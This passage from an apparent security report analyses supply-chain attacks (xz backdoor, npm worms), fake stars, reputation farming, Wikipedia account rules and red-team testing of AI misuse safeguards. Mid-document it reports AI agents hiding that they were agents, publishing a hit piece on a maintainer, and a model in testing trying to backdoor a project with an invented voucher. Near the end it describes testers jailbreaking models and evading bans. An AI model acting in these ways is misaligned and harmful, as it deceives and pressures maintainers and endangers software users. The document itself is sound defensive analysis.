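Chiang's larger objection is that limits on strangers reduce the volume of contributions but do little for security, because attackers such as the one behind the xz backdoor use accounts that a project already trusts. Projects can, however, limit what a stranger's code can do. GitHub runs automated jobs for projects, and one trigger for them, `pull_request_target`, gives a job access to the project's secrets, such as the passwords it uses to publish software. If the job runs code from a stranger's pull request, that code can steal those secrets.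 In *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), GitHub announced that it would block the trigger in public projects unless they explicitly allow it. Buying an older account would not help an attacker get around this block, as it could with a limit based on account age.

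## Code hosting: trust that is farmed, bought or stolen

Some attackers earn a project's trust through real work, and others steal an account from someone who has earned it. Attackers can also buy signs of popularity, though the evidence suggests that these are much less useful.

### Two years of useful work: the xz backdoor

xz is a free compression library, code that many Linux systems use to make files smaller. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him a small, harmless change, and more useful changes followed.

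According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began complaining on the project's mailing list in spring 2022. They said Collin was too slow and should hand the project over to someone else. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems, and in June he wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". Many of the complainers' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented those people.

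By the end of December 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. The Intercept (2024) reports that Tan, as a co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval.

On February 23, 2024, Tan added malicious code disguised as test files. The next day's release included a script, missing from the public code, that built the hidden code into the library. On Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, three popular versions of Linux, the remote login program loads this library, so the attacker could have run any command on an affected server without logging in.

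The engineer Andres Freund found the backdoor because remote logins on his Debian system were using a lot of processing power, as he explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). He warned Debian privately on March 28 and the public a day later. By then the backdoor had been available for 33 days and had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora.

The Jia Tan account would have met almost any age or reputation requirement well before the attack. *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* (Evan Boehs, 2024) dates the account to 2021, and I used that year to work out the latest dates on which it could have met the age rules below.

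| Rule | When Jia Tan would have met it |
|---|---|
| Account at least 30 days old | January 30, 2022, at the latest |
| More than three accepted changes, as Godot asks before new features | April 22, 2022, at the latest |
| A maintainer's personal approval, as with Vouch | June 29, 2022, at the latest |
| Permission to change the code directly | December 30, 2022, at the latest |
| Account at least two years old | December 31, 2023, at the latest |

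The risk of losing this record did not deter the attacker either. Suppose rebuilding it would take a programmer paid $10,000 a month another 28 months, at a cost of $280,000. With an even chance of getting caught, the expected loss is $140,000, and a backdoor into so many servers is surely worth more.

The complainers had no record, but they could still make an exhausted volunteer feel guilty. A Linux Foundation alert now lists endorsements from unknown members among the warning signs of a takeover, along with newcomers who press for maintainer status.

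### Stolen records: Shai-Hulud and its successors

Stealing a trusted account is quicker than building trust in a new one. npm is the largest registry of *packages* for the JavaScript programming language. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that other programs include, and one program may depend on hundreds of them.

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm by stealing package maintainers' credentials. When a developer installed an infected package, a script searched the computer for passwords and access tokens. If it found an npm token, it logged in as the developer, added itself to their other packages and published new versions, exposing anyone who installed them to the same attack.

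The worm infected over 500 npm packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Some of them came from the security company CrowdStrike (CERT Coordination Center, *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem*, 2025). GitHub, which runs npm, learned of the attack on September 14 and removed the packages it had identified (GitHub, *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*).

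A second wave hit packages from the software companies Zapier, PostHog and Postman, BeyondMachines reports. On March 31, 2026, attackers used a stolen npm account to publish versions of the popular package axios that gave them remote control of users' computers. In August, a campaign called ChainDrop began with the GitHub account of one maintainer of keyv, a storage library with about 127 million downloads a week. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counted more than 430 infected packages. On the same day, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported three times as many, perhaps because the worm was still spreading. By October, Trent (2026) was describing such attacks as ordinary in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*.

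An old, respected account is worth more to a thief than a new one, for the same reasons that platforms trust it. Someone who publishes a malicious package from a new account has to persuade people to install it, whereas a malicious version of keyv starts with keyv's existing users, many of whom accept new versions automatically. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, usually checks for new versions every day.

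Stealing an account is also about as hard whether its owner has published for ten years or ten days. If the thief is caught, the owner's reputation suffers and the thief loses nothing, so the threat of losing that reputation deters owners but not thieves. The thief also gets any exemption a project gives to established contributors.

### Buying stars

GitHub users can *star* a project, much as they might like a post on social media. Developers often look at star counts when choosing software, so merchants sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade with StarScout, a detector that searched public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024.

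StarScout looks for accounts that star a single project, do almost nothing else and then go silent. It also looks for groups of at least 50 accounts that star the same ten or more projects, with at least 25 of them starring each project within 30 days. Like SynchroTrap, this search relies on sellers having to deliver by a deadline.

The search found about six million suspicious stars. Sellers' accounts may also star famous projects to look normal, so He and colleagues kept only projects where fake stars made up most of the stars in one month and over a tenth of all the project's stars. That left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts.

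In a test on a known malware campaign, StarScout found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts. There was no direct way to measure false alarms, but by January 2025, 90% of the projects it had flagged no longer existed, compared with 5% of a random sample, which suggests that most flags were right. The detector ignores projects with fewer than 50 suspicious stars, so it misses small purchases.

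Most of the deleted projects appear to have been malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. Few reached a wide audience. Only 78 of the 18,617 appeared on the archived lists of GitHub's trending projects, although the archive covers just five programming languages.

Bought stars also did little to attract real ones. Across projects and months, a 1% rise in fake stars was followed by 0.07% more real stars the next month, compared with 0.36% after a 1% rise in real stars. At that rate, a project that doubled its monthly fake stars would get about 5% more real stars a month later, or one extra star if it normally gained 20 a month. After two months the association turned slightly negative. The study can't show that buying stars caused these changes, since owners who buy them may also neglect their projects.

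Users give stars to projects, while the permissions in this report mostly depend on an account's own record. An attacker could use fake stars to make a project look popular and impress a maintainer, but He and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had done this. Many of the accounts that starred projects in groups had been active for as long as ordinary users, so a minimum account age would not have excluded them.

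### Farming a contribution record

People with no plans to attack anyone also farm reputations on GitHub, because recruiters look at profiles to see which projects someone has contributed to and how often. In February 2024 job seekers flooded Express.js, a popular web framework, with worthless pull requests. Gooding (2024), in *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs*, describes an even easier method, in which accounts approved pull requests that projects had merged more than a year earlier. This put an approved change to a famous project on each account's profile. The Open Source Security Foundation, which issued the warning, had not seen this lead to an attack.

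AI has made farming with real contributions almost as easy. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (2026), a maintainer named Neil describes a contributor who had done almost nothing on GitHub since late 2018 and then sent three pull requests correcting spelling and grammar in code comments. Claude had made the corrections, which were fine. Neil closed the pull requests anyway because he thought they were meant to improve a CV, and he did not want to encourage more.

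The account was old enough to pass any plausible age check, including the age exemption that GitHub now offers projects. If Neil had accepted all three changes, the account would also have started to build a record of merged work, even though its owner had shown no knowledge of the project.

AI agents can farm trust continuously. One calling itself Kai Gritun opened over 100 pull requests in two weeks, Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Several established projects accepted its code without knowing that it was an agent. It then emailed maintainers to offer its paid services, citing the accepted changes as proof of competence. This looks like marketing, but an attacker could use the same kind of record to ask for more access.

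An agent can also put pressure on a maintainer. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) is a volunteer's account of how an agent published an attack on his character after he closed its pull request to the plotting library matplotlib. Jia Tan's supporters had earlier pressured a maintainer with complaints. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model invented a second person to vouch for its code during a test.

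Documented cases are still few. None of these agents spent months earning a maintainer's trust and then used it in a real attack, as Jia Tan did. An attacker who succeeded at this would be hard to notice, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody is trying.

Attackers have a financial incentive to try this with AI agents. Suppose running one persona with an agent costs $50 a month. The $280,000 that would pay a programmer to be Jia Tan for 28 months could instead pay for 200 personas, each helping a different project. If each had a 5% chance of gaining release rights, about ten would succeed, whereas the programmer would have a 5% chance of succeeding once. These figures are invented, and GitHub might be able to link 200 personas run by one operator through signs they share. But maintainers have no reason to suspect a persona that does useful work for their project.

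### Controls on publishing

If a good record can belong to an attacker, projects also need checks that apply to every release. Many attacks have relied on a stolen access token, a kind of password that lets a program publish packages. New npm publishing tokens used to be able to last forever, but since October 2025 they have expired after seven days by default and 90 days at most, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). As with API keys, expiry limits hamper a thief who is slow to use a token, but not a worm that uses it within minutes.

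With *trusted publishing*, a project tells npm which build system may publish its packages, and that system receives a short-lived credential for each release instead of using a stored token. npm also records a signed statement, called *provenance*, of where and how the system built the package (GitHub, 2025). If the project has turned off other ways of publishing, a stolen npm password is not enough to publish a release.

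Building xz from the public code would also have left out the extra script, which was only in the release package Jia Tan prepared. Arch Linux, another version of Linux, switched to building xz this way the day Freund reported the backdoor. But the hidden test files were in the public code too, and a maintainer who controls that code could have activated them in some other way.

ChainDrop's attackers got past provenance by taking over the maintainer's GitHub account. They added malicious files to the official code and made a release, which GitHub's build system signed as usual. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions that also had valid provenance. Provenance shows which system built a package, but not whether the person who changed the code had honest intentions or even owned the account.

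Since May 2026 npm maintainers have been able to hold each release until someone approves it with a second login factor (GitHub). This stops a worm that has stolen only the build system's credentials. But the approver can be the person who wrote the code, so this option would not have stopped Jia Tan. Guarding against a dishonest maintainer requires approval from a second person.

xz hardly had one. An analysis on a University of Calgary website found that Collin and Jia Tan had made 96% of all the project's changes. Everyone else together had made 110 out of 2,657. A reviewer also has to understand what they approve, and Jia Tan hid the malicious code in test files that people can't read. A reviewer could have insisted on a script that generated those files, but only if they had the time to ask. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* identifies this shortage of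 reviewers, along with poor control of permissions, as what leaves projects exposed.

### Limits on sudden changes

A thief often has to change something about an account before using it. Since June, npm has made its most important accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or logs in with a recovery code, which gives the owner time to notice. The delay doesn't help if the thief has a working token and changes nothing.

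A platform could also compare an account's releases with its past behaviour. If a maintainer usually publishes one package a month, publishing 20 in ten minutes should need fresh approval. This rate limit on trusted accounts could stop a worm even if some infected releases got through.

Suppose a stolen account can publish 20 packages, and each infected release leads to the theft of 0.2 more accounts before npm removes it. Each stolen account then leads to

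20 × 0.2 = 4

more, and after five rounds the latest round alone includes over 1,000 accounts. If npm held everything after an account's third release for approval, each stolen account would lead to only 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 more. The outbreak would die out after reaching an average of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 accounts. Some honest teams release 20 related packages together, so they would have to approve the batch each time. That is a small cost, provided the approval uses something that the thief has not stolen.

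### Waiting before installing

Users can protect themselves with a *cooldown*, which makes their software wait some days before accepting a new version so that others have time to find anything malicious. The wait depends on the age of the release rather than the age of the publisher's account, so an attacker can't shorten it by stealing an old account.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, ten months after GitHub introduced the option, 135 had adopted a cooldown. Security was the main reason they gave, and seven days was the most common wait. In July GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot's routine updates. A developer who installs a package by hand doesn't get that protection, although several installation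 tools offer a similar setting.

A short wait works well against worms, which have to spread quickly and so attract attention. Security companies were publishing analyses of ChainDrop within about a day of its start. Waiting works badly against a hidden backdoor. For the first malicious xz release, a seven-day wait would have ended on March 2, and even a 30-day wait would have ended three days before Freund raised the alarm.

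Somebody also has to check a release during the wait. Automatic scanners can do some of this, but in September the Shai-Hulud code, which researchers had already documented, reappeared in four npm releases after 111 days (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). It got past npm's own scanning before the security company Aikido caught it. Freund found the xz backdoor only because he was running a test version of Debian. If every user waited a week, problems that appear only in use would be found a week later.

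### When the release is an urgent fix

The same wait leaves known security holes open. Once a project publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Two days before it published Muncaster's report, Infosecurity Magazine reported that attackers linked to China were exploiting new flaws in under a day. A seven-day wait, or even a three-day one, would leave users exposed for most of the dangerous period.

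Suppose a company installs 1,000 updates a year and one in 10,000 is malicious. Without a wait it would install 0.1 malicious updates a year. A seven-day wait that catches 90% of them prevents 0.09 incidents. But suppose ten of the updates fix serious flaws, and every day without a fix carries a 1% chance of a break-in. Delaying those ten for a week causes

10 × 7 × 1% = 0.7

break-ins a year, almost eight times as many incidents as the wait prevents.

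Exempting security fixes from the wait, as Dependabot does, keeps the company's full benefit of 0.09 only if all ten are exempt. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and if one of the ten fixes has no security label, delaying it adds 0.07 incidents a year. A three-day wait might catch only 80% of malicious releases, preventing 0.08 incidents a year, but delaying the unlabelled fix would then add only 0.03. On these invented figures the shorter wait is better, with a net benefit of 0.05 against 0.02.

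The exemption also encourages a thief to present a malicious release as an urgent fix, so a platform should not accept the publisher's word, however trusted the account. It can require a security notice that someone outside the project has checked, but the check may take hours that users who need a genuine fix don't have. A company can reduce the risk from this delay by having its own staff review the few fixes that affect its most exposed systems and install them at once.

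## Measuring and reducing the cost to legitimate newcomers

A rule that delays a rare malicious update also delays all the useful ones. Rules for new accounts have the same problem, because most people who open accounts are honest.

Suppose 100,000 accounts open in a month and 2% of them are abusive. A check that holds back 90% of the abusive accounts and 10% of the honest ones would stop 1,800 abusive accounts and 9,800 honest ones, so about 84% of the accounts it stops would be honest.

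Catching every abusive account would lower the share of held accounts that belong to honest newcomers only to 83%. Holding 1% of honest newcomers instead of 10% would lower it to 35%. The share also falls when abuse is common. During an attack in which 20% of new accounts are abusive, the original check would hold 18,000 abusive accounts and 8,000 honest ones. A rule that is too harsh in an ordinary month may therefore be reasonable during an attack.

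Holding an honest newcomer does little harm if they come back the next day. If a fifth of the honest newcomers give up, the platform loses 1,960 of them to stop 1,800 abusive accounts. That is worthwhile if the abusive accounts are spammers who would each send a thousand messages, but not if they would only post off topic. The number who give up is hard to measure because a platform can count the accounts that never return, but not the people who saw the sign-up form and closed the page.

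The best evidence comes from wikis (websites that readers can edit), because they publicly record every edit and whether anyone later undid it.

### Good newcomers who left Wikipedia

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues investigated whether the site's defences against bad edits had driven good editors away in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2012). They sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Volunteers judged each newcomer's first session of edits without seeing when it took place. From 2006 onwards, about four in five newcomers were at least trying to help.

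Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of these well-meaning newcomers who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share who were still editing two months or more later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and did not recover. Each sample had only about 80 of these newcomers, so the number still editing fell from roughly 20 to nine.

Undone edits can explain only part of the fall in the share of newcomers who stayed. That share fell by 14 percentage points, but the increase in undone edits would have lowered it by only about three, even if every newcomer who had an edit undone had left immediately. Halfaker and colleagues also found that deleting newcomers' articles discouraged them, and that newcomers became less likely to stay each year for reasons their model did not capture.

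How editors rejected contributions may also matter. In early 2006 they used no semi-automatic tools to undo well-meaning newcomers' edits, but by 2010 they used them for about 40% of these rejections. Newcomers whose edits were rejected with a tool were less likely to stay than those whose edits were rejected by hand, although the estimate for well-meaning newcomers is very imprecise.

Wikipedia advises people to discuss an undone edit with the person who undid it. In 2010, when newcomers tried to do this, editors who had undone the edit by hand replied 56% of the time. Editors who had used Huggle, a program for judging edits quickly, replied only 7% of the time on average. Another 918 newcomers tried to start discussions with bots, which could not answer.

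### Requiring an account

Many wikis let people edit without an account. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis that stopped doing so. Wikia (now Fandom), a company that hosts wikis mostly about games and television, supplied the list. Hill and Shaw compared the eight weeks before each change with the eight weeks after, using a model with a separate trend for each wiki to test for a sudden jump at the change.

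In a typical wiki, edits that somebody later undid fell by 77%, from 44 a week to 10, but edits that stood also fell by 34%, from 617 to 409. The requirement therefore prevented about six good edits for each bad one.

People who already had accounts also made about 37% fewer lasting edits, even though the rule did not apply to them. Hill and Shaw think that strangers' edits, including poor ones, prompt regular members to improve a page. Part of the fall may be less worrying, because undoing vandalism is itself an edit and account holders did over 92% of it. If each of the 34 bad edits would have taken one edit to undo, then 34 of the 208 lost edits were cleanup that was no longer needed. That still leaves about five lost edits for each bad edit prevented.

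The wikis' own administrators chose to require accounts, and Hill and Shaw had no comparable group of wikis without that requirement, so they don't claim the results apply to other wikis. Lasting edits fell on 86 of the wikis they studied and rose on 50.

Sign-ups alone would have made this rule look successful, because the number of accounts making a first edit rose by 22%, although that estimate is fragile. *Value of IP Editing*, a Wikimedia research page, describes an experiment in which Wikipedia asked people to register before editing without requiring it. Registrations tripled, but overall productivity fell by 25% because fewer people finished their edits. Making it clearer that people could continue without an account reduced the loss to 15%.

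### Why Portuguese Wikipedia seemed to lose less

Portuguese Wikipedia began requiring accounts to edit in October 2020. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, compared each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, and its *Impact report for Login Required Experiment on Portuguese Wikipedia* found that good edits hardly changed. Persian Wikipedia began a six-month trial of the same requirement in October 2021, and its results were closer to those of the fan wikis. The foundation's *Measure impact of requiring login to edit articles on Persian Wikipedia* compares one week before the change with one eight weeks later.

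| Site | Edits that others undid | Good edits |
|---|---|---|
| 136 fan wikis | −77% | −34% |
| Portuguese Wikipedia | −44% to −47% | −1% to +6% |
| Persian Wikipedia | −45% | −19% |

One reason for the difference may be how easily people could register. Portuguese Wikipedia changed its edit button to lead straight to the login page and added a banner explaining why. New accounts rose by 20% in the first quarter and 26% in the second. Persian Wikipedia displayed a message suggesting that people request changes on an article's discussion page. Neither sign-ups nor these requests increased noticeably, and one Persian Wikipedia editor concluded that people had given up.

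The Portuguese figures leave out edits that undo other edits, while Hill and Shaw's seem to include them. A comparison with the previous year can also hide a loss. In the first quarter after the Portuguese requirement began, edits across all Wikipedias rose by 13.5%. If Portuguese Wikipedia had grown as fast, it would have had about 204,000 good edits a month instead of 178,000. But the foundation's forecast gave no statistical evidence of harm, so the size of any loss is uncertain.

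Bayer (2021), in *IP editors, inclusiveness and empathy, cyclones, and world heritage*, suggests another explanation. The foundation had built features to help newcomers, but only people with accounts saw them, so requiring accounts made the features available to everyone. This effect must be small, because the foundation estimated that the features increased edits by 0.3%.

The requirement also benefited Portuguese newcomers who did register. Vandalism fell so much that administrators needed to lock 40–78% fewer pages, which left more for newcomers to edit. Established editors could also leave them messages. According to one editor, internet providers in Brazil assign a new address at each connection, so a warning to someone without an account would almost never reach them.

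### Restricting one action

In a six-month trial from September 2017, the English Wikipedia let only autoconfirmed accounts (four days old, with ten edits) create articles. Newer accounts could still improve existing articles or write a draft for a volunteer to review. Editors first asked for this trial in 2011, according to Kudpung's *ACTRIAL wrap-up* (2018).

Wikipedia's *Autoconfirmed article creation trial/Post-trial Research Report* compares the first two months of the trial with earlier years. About 151,000 people registered each month, much as before, and the average newcomer edited as much. Of the newcomers, 3.3% were still editing in their fifth week, compared with 2.8% in earlier autumns, though the researchers could not tell whether the trial caused the increase. Editors had far fewer unsuitable articles to delete.

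However, these averages include many newcomers who never tried to write an article. Suppose 5% of newcomers try, 3% of all newcomers normally stay, and the rule drives away a fifth of the would-be authors who would have stayed. The overall share would fall from 3% to 2.97%, a change too small to detect. The researchers also looked at people who wrote drafts, of whom about 4.6% stayed, compared with 5.2% in earlier years. The difference was no longer significant once they allowed for the different mix of people now writing drafts.

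The trial moved much of the work to draft reviewers, whose backlog grew faster than in any earlier period on record. Only about 1.2% of pages that started as drafts became articles. Some drafts were advertisements, but most of the extra ones were apparently not bad enough to delete. One administrator complained that reviewers were rejecting promising drafts for trivial style faults. Thousands of editors could have fixed those faults in a published article, but only the newcomer was likely to work on a draft.

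Editors still voted 207 to 26 in April 2018 to make the rule permanent (Kudpung, 2018). The rule benefited established editors, who could vote, while many of the newcomers it burdened had already left.

### Who pays most

Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, point out that some people have no credit card, phone, home address or citizenship, while others have several of each. A rule that requires one of these therefore blocks honest people who have none but lets in attackers who have several.

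Model providers often combine such requirements, so a customer needs a way to pay, an accepted document for some models, and an address in a country the provider serves. Anthropic's refusal to sell Claude in China did not stop the three laboratories that copied it, but it does shut out a student there who follows the rules. Even having documents was not enough for the business customer who had already used an ID for a personal OpenAI account.

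Spending caps delay small developers. Suppose a request costs two cents and a new app has 1,000 users who each send 25 requests a month. The developer would reach the $500 monthly cap on Anthropic's Start tier, and a new business has no usage history to earn a higher one. OpenAI's highest tier requires $500 of credit, which is easy for a funded company to find but much harder for a student.

In open-source projects, a student may have a new account, no accepted code and a network address that hundreds of classmates share, all of which count against them. Someone new to a site can also have years of good work elsewhere. During the English Wikipedia's trial, an experienced editor from another language's Wikipedia had to submit a translation of their own article as a draft.

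Some people have good reasons to avoid leaving a record. Friedman and Resnick note that online support groups for people with AIDS could not work without some guarantee of anonymity. One opponent of the Portuguese requirement said that established users, including administrators, bullied others, and editing without an account let people contribute without becoming targets.

### A small allowance for everyone

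A platform can restrict what newcomers do without shutting them out. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 new accounts are abusive, and each new account is limited to ten actions a day. The abusive accounts can take at most 20,000 actions a day. If honest newcomers average three each, they take 294,000, so abuse makes up at most about 6% of newcomers' activity.

As with any per-account limit, an attacker can get more by opening more accounts, and a model provider still has to keep its riskiest abilities out of the allowance.

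The alternative route a platform offers must also be useful. English Wikipedia let newcomers write drafts, but few became articles, and Persian Wikipedia sent people to discussion pages that they did not use. A platform should therefore count how many people get through the alternative route, as well as how many are offered it.

Better guidance puts no burden on honest newcomers, but it may not achieve much. Bayer (2024), in *"Newcomer Homepage" feature mostly fails to boost new editors*, reports that the largest experiment yet with Wikipedia's features for newcomers had mostly null results.

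### Appeals and vouching

People can correct a mistake only if the platform tells them which kind of rule stopped them and how to appeal.

Appeals take staff time. Suppose half of the 9,800 honest people in the first example appeal, and all 1,800 abusers do too because a language model writes their appeals. At five minutes each, the 6,700 appeals take about 560 hours. If reviewers decide nine out of ten correctly, they release 4,410 honest people and 180 abusers. The other 5,390 honest people remain blocked, mostly because they never appealed. A platform could automatically release anyone it has not answered within a day, but attackers could then get in by flooding the queue.

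The number of appeals is also a poor measure of how many mistakes a platform makes. When maintainers flagged code as slop, only 4.1% of its authors protested. If honest newcomers appealed at that rate, about 400 of the 9,800 would do so. Even if all of them succeeded, a platform that counted only successful appeals as mistakes would estimate that it had wrongly stopped fewer than 4% of the people it held, when the true figure was 84%.

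Vouching lets someone who knows a newcomer help them get access sooner. The English Wikipedia's rule caused trouble at editathons, where volunteers teach beginners to write articles, because the beginners' accounts were too new to publish them. Experienced coaches could publish the articles for them, and editors discussed letting organisers approve newcomers' accounts. Organisers have met the newcomers, so their approval is harder to fake than an edit count. As with Vouch, though, this doesn't help people who know nobody. A platform can limit the damage from an organiser's stolen account by capping approvals, for example at 30 per event, and by withdrawing them all if several of the approved accounts turn out to be abusive.

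Giving newcomers a choice of routes would help those who cannot use one of them. Someone without money could wait, and someone in a hurry could find a sponsor. However, as with GitHub's automatic exemptions, attackers would choose whichever route is easiest for them.

### Entry fees and deposits

Friedman and Resnick considered replacing newcomers' dues with an entry fee, which would also make it costly to cheat and return under a new name. If the platform shares the fees among its members, the average member gets the money back, but those who stay only briefly do not.

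Fees fail when some people are much richer than others. In one example, players stay for ten rounds on average and gain at most 1 per round, so membership is worth no more than 10. Money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. A fee must exceed 100 to stop a rich player from gaining 1 by cheating and then paying to come back. No poor player would pay that for a membership worth 10, so a fee that deters rich players from cheating also excludes every poor player.

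A refundable deposit costs honest people much less than a fee. If a platform holds $20 for 90 days, someone who borrows the money at 20% annual interest pays about $1. If a ban forfeits the deposit, an attacker with a 90% chance of being banned loses $18 per account on average, and needs $200,000 to run 10,000 accounts at once. But people who don't have $20 to spare still can't join, and an honest person who is banned by mistake loses money as well as access. Friedman and Resnick note that a deposit needs an authority to decide who has misbehaved, whereas a fee does not.

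### One identifier per person

Friedman and Resnick's other proposal, which does not depend on money, is for an intermediary to give each person one identifier for a community and never replace it. People may still join under ordinary names, but others distrust those names, so honest people have reason to use the permanent identifier. Newcomers who use it can be fully trusted immediately, because they can't misbehave and then get another one.

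The identifier need not reveal its owner's identity. Friedman and Resnick explain the method, called a *blind signature*, using an envelope and carbon paper. A person writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has not had an identifier before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet inside. The person then removes the sheet and has a signed pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen. Encryption can do the same electronically. An intermediary could still guess who owns a pseudonym that appears just after it signs an envelope, so people should wait a random time before using theirs.

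This is an early design for a *personhood credential*, a proof that its holder is a real person. Each person can get only one, and it need not reveal who they are. In 2026, some large platforms use parts of the idea. Reddit prefers to check that a human runs a suspicious account without learning who, but one person could pass the check for many accounts unless it also detects repeats. OpenAI's identity check limits each person to one account, but it requires an official document. A personhood credential would combine Reddit's privacy with OpenAI's limit.

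Any proof required for entry can exclude people who can't get it, as a passport-based credential excludes people without passports. Ford and Strauss proposed *pseudonym parties* to avoid relying on documents. These are local events that all take place on the same day each year. Each attendee gets a certificate and a hand stamp that takes days to wear off, so nobody can collect two certificates. The certificate lets its holder open one account on each participating service. Ford and Strauss expected the cost per person to be similar to that of an election, which was typically $1 to $3 per voter in rich countries. But people who are housebound, at work or far from an event would miss out.

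A permanent identifier also makes mistakes more serious. In Friedman and Resnick's model, others punish a player for one round and then trust her again, but someone whose only identifier is permanently banned from a platform cannot return. Ford and Strauss's certificates last a year, so a banned person can start again at the next pseudonym party.

People can also sell or rent their credentials. Someone who uses the service would lose their own access, but someone who never intends to use it loses nothing. Suppose 50 million people hold a credential for a service they don't use, and one in 1,000 sells it for $10. An attacker could buy 50,000 accounts for $500,000. Each account would cost far more than the 26 cents an American phone verification costs, and every ban would shrink the supply, but a government could still afford the total.

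Whoever issues the credentials could refuse one to a political opponent, or secretly create thousands for itself. Blind signatures stop an issuer from learning who uses which pseudonym, but they prevent neither of these abuses. Ford and Strauss would let people choose among several organisers, and let services choose which organisers to trust. That works for their pseudonym parties because nobody can attend two at once. If issuers checked documents instead, one person might be able to open five accounts with a service that accepted five issuers, unless the issuers compared their records. Comparing records would let the issuers learn more about everyone who had applied.

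## Testing whether the defence works

Account rules burden honest newcomers, so a platform needs to know what protection they provide. It can count common abuse such as spam, but serious misuse of an AI model is too rare to measure this way. A provider that expects two attempts a year would see none in about one year in seven by chance. It therefore has to hire people to test its safeguards by attacking them.

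### The main test and the ban evaluation

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could test whether its safeguards work. The method covers only novices, meaning people with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, so it does not apply to organised groups such as the laboratories that copied Claude.

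For the main test, experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the help a novice would need. Paid testers then try to get the model to answer them, using anything a novice could use, including jailbreaks for sale online. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). It also tracks how many requests each tester gets answered and how much time they spend.

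The developer tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds to their recorded time the hours it would take to get a new account. Testers earn more for getting answers quickly, so they still have a reason to avoid bans. The developer doesn't ban them for real because they would then spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would be more erratic.

The number of hours to add comes from a separate *ban evaluation*, in which another team tries to regain access despite the identity checks. These testers can't break the law, so experts estimate how much faster an illegal method would be. That estimate could decide the result, because a team that uses only legal methods might need a week to open a second account, while a criminal could buy a synthetic identity for $200 in an afternoon.

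### What a ban adds

Suppose the provider bans a tester after every 8 hours of work. If a new account takes 3 hours to get, each 8 hours of work takes 11 hours in total, an increase of 37.5%. If a new account takes 40 hours, the total is 48 hours, six times as long as the work alone. Detection is equally fast in both cases, but each ban delays the tester only by the time needed to replace the account. With 3-hour accounts, catching the tester twice as fast would raise the added time only from 37.5% to 75%.

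The ban evaluation should also measure how long it takes to open many accounts, because later ones may take less time. Suppose the first takes 40 hours, but the tester can then use the same documents to open nine more in an hour each. The ten accounts take 49 hours, or 4.9 each. If the rest of the task takes 80 hours, opening them raises the total time by 61%, whereas ten accounts at 40 hours each would raise it to six times as long.

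Maleki and colleagues used prices from the 2014 study of Google accounts to calculate the error from pricing every phone-verified account separately. A code that verified one account cost 14 cents, while a SIM card that could verify at least five cost between 14 and 42 cents. Separate pricing overstated the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. With SIM cards at 42 cents, a limit of three accounts per number would have removed the attacker's saving without raising the price for someone who wanted one account. Raising the price of a code by one cent would have burdened only honest users, because the attacker was buying SIM cards.

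### From added time to reduced risk

Clymer and colleagues then estimate how many would-be attackers the extra time would put off. Without safeguards, someone who can use Q answers a day needs r / Q days to get r answers. With safeguards, they need

r / Q + E(r)

days, where E(r) is the time testers spent getting round the safeguards, including the time added for bans. The model assumes that the same answers give the same chance of success, only later, and that some people will have given up by then. The expected harm in a year is

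number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

The developer subtracts the harm it would expect if the model did not exist, and the remainder is the risk that the model adds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so an attempt takes 20 days without safeguards. Suppose also that testers need 80 hours, or ten working days, to get those answers if bans don't delay them, that half of the remaining attackers give up every 30 days, and that anyone who gets all 100 answers succeeds.

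| Safeguards | Days spent getting round them | Length of attempt | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 days | 63% |
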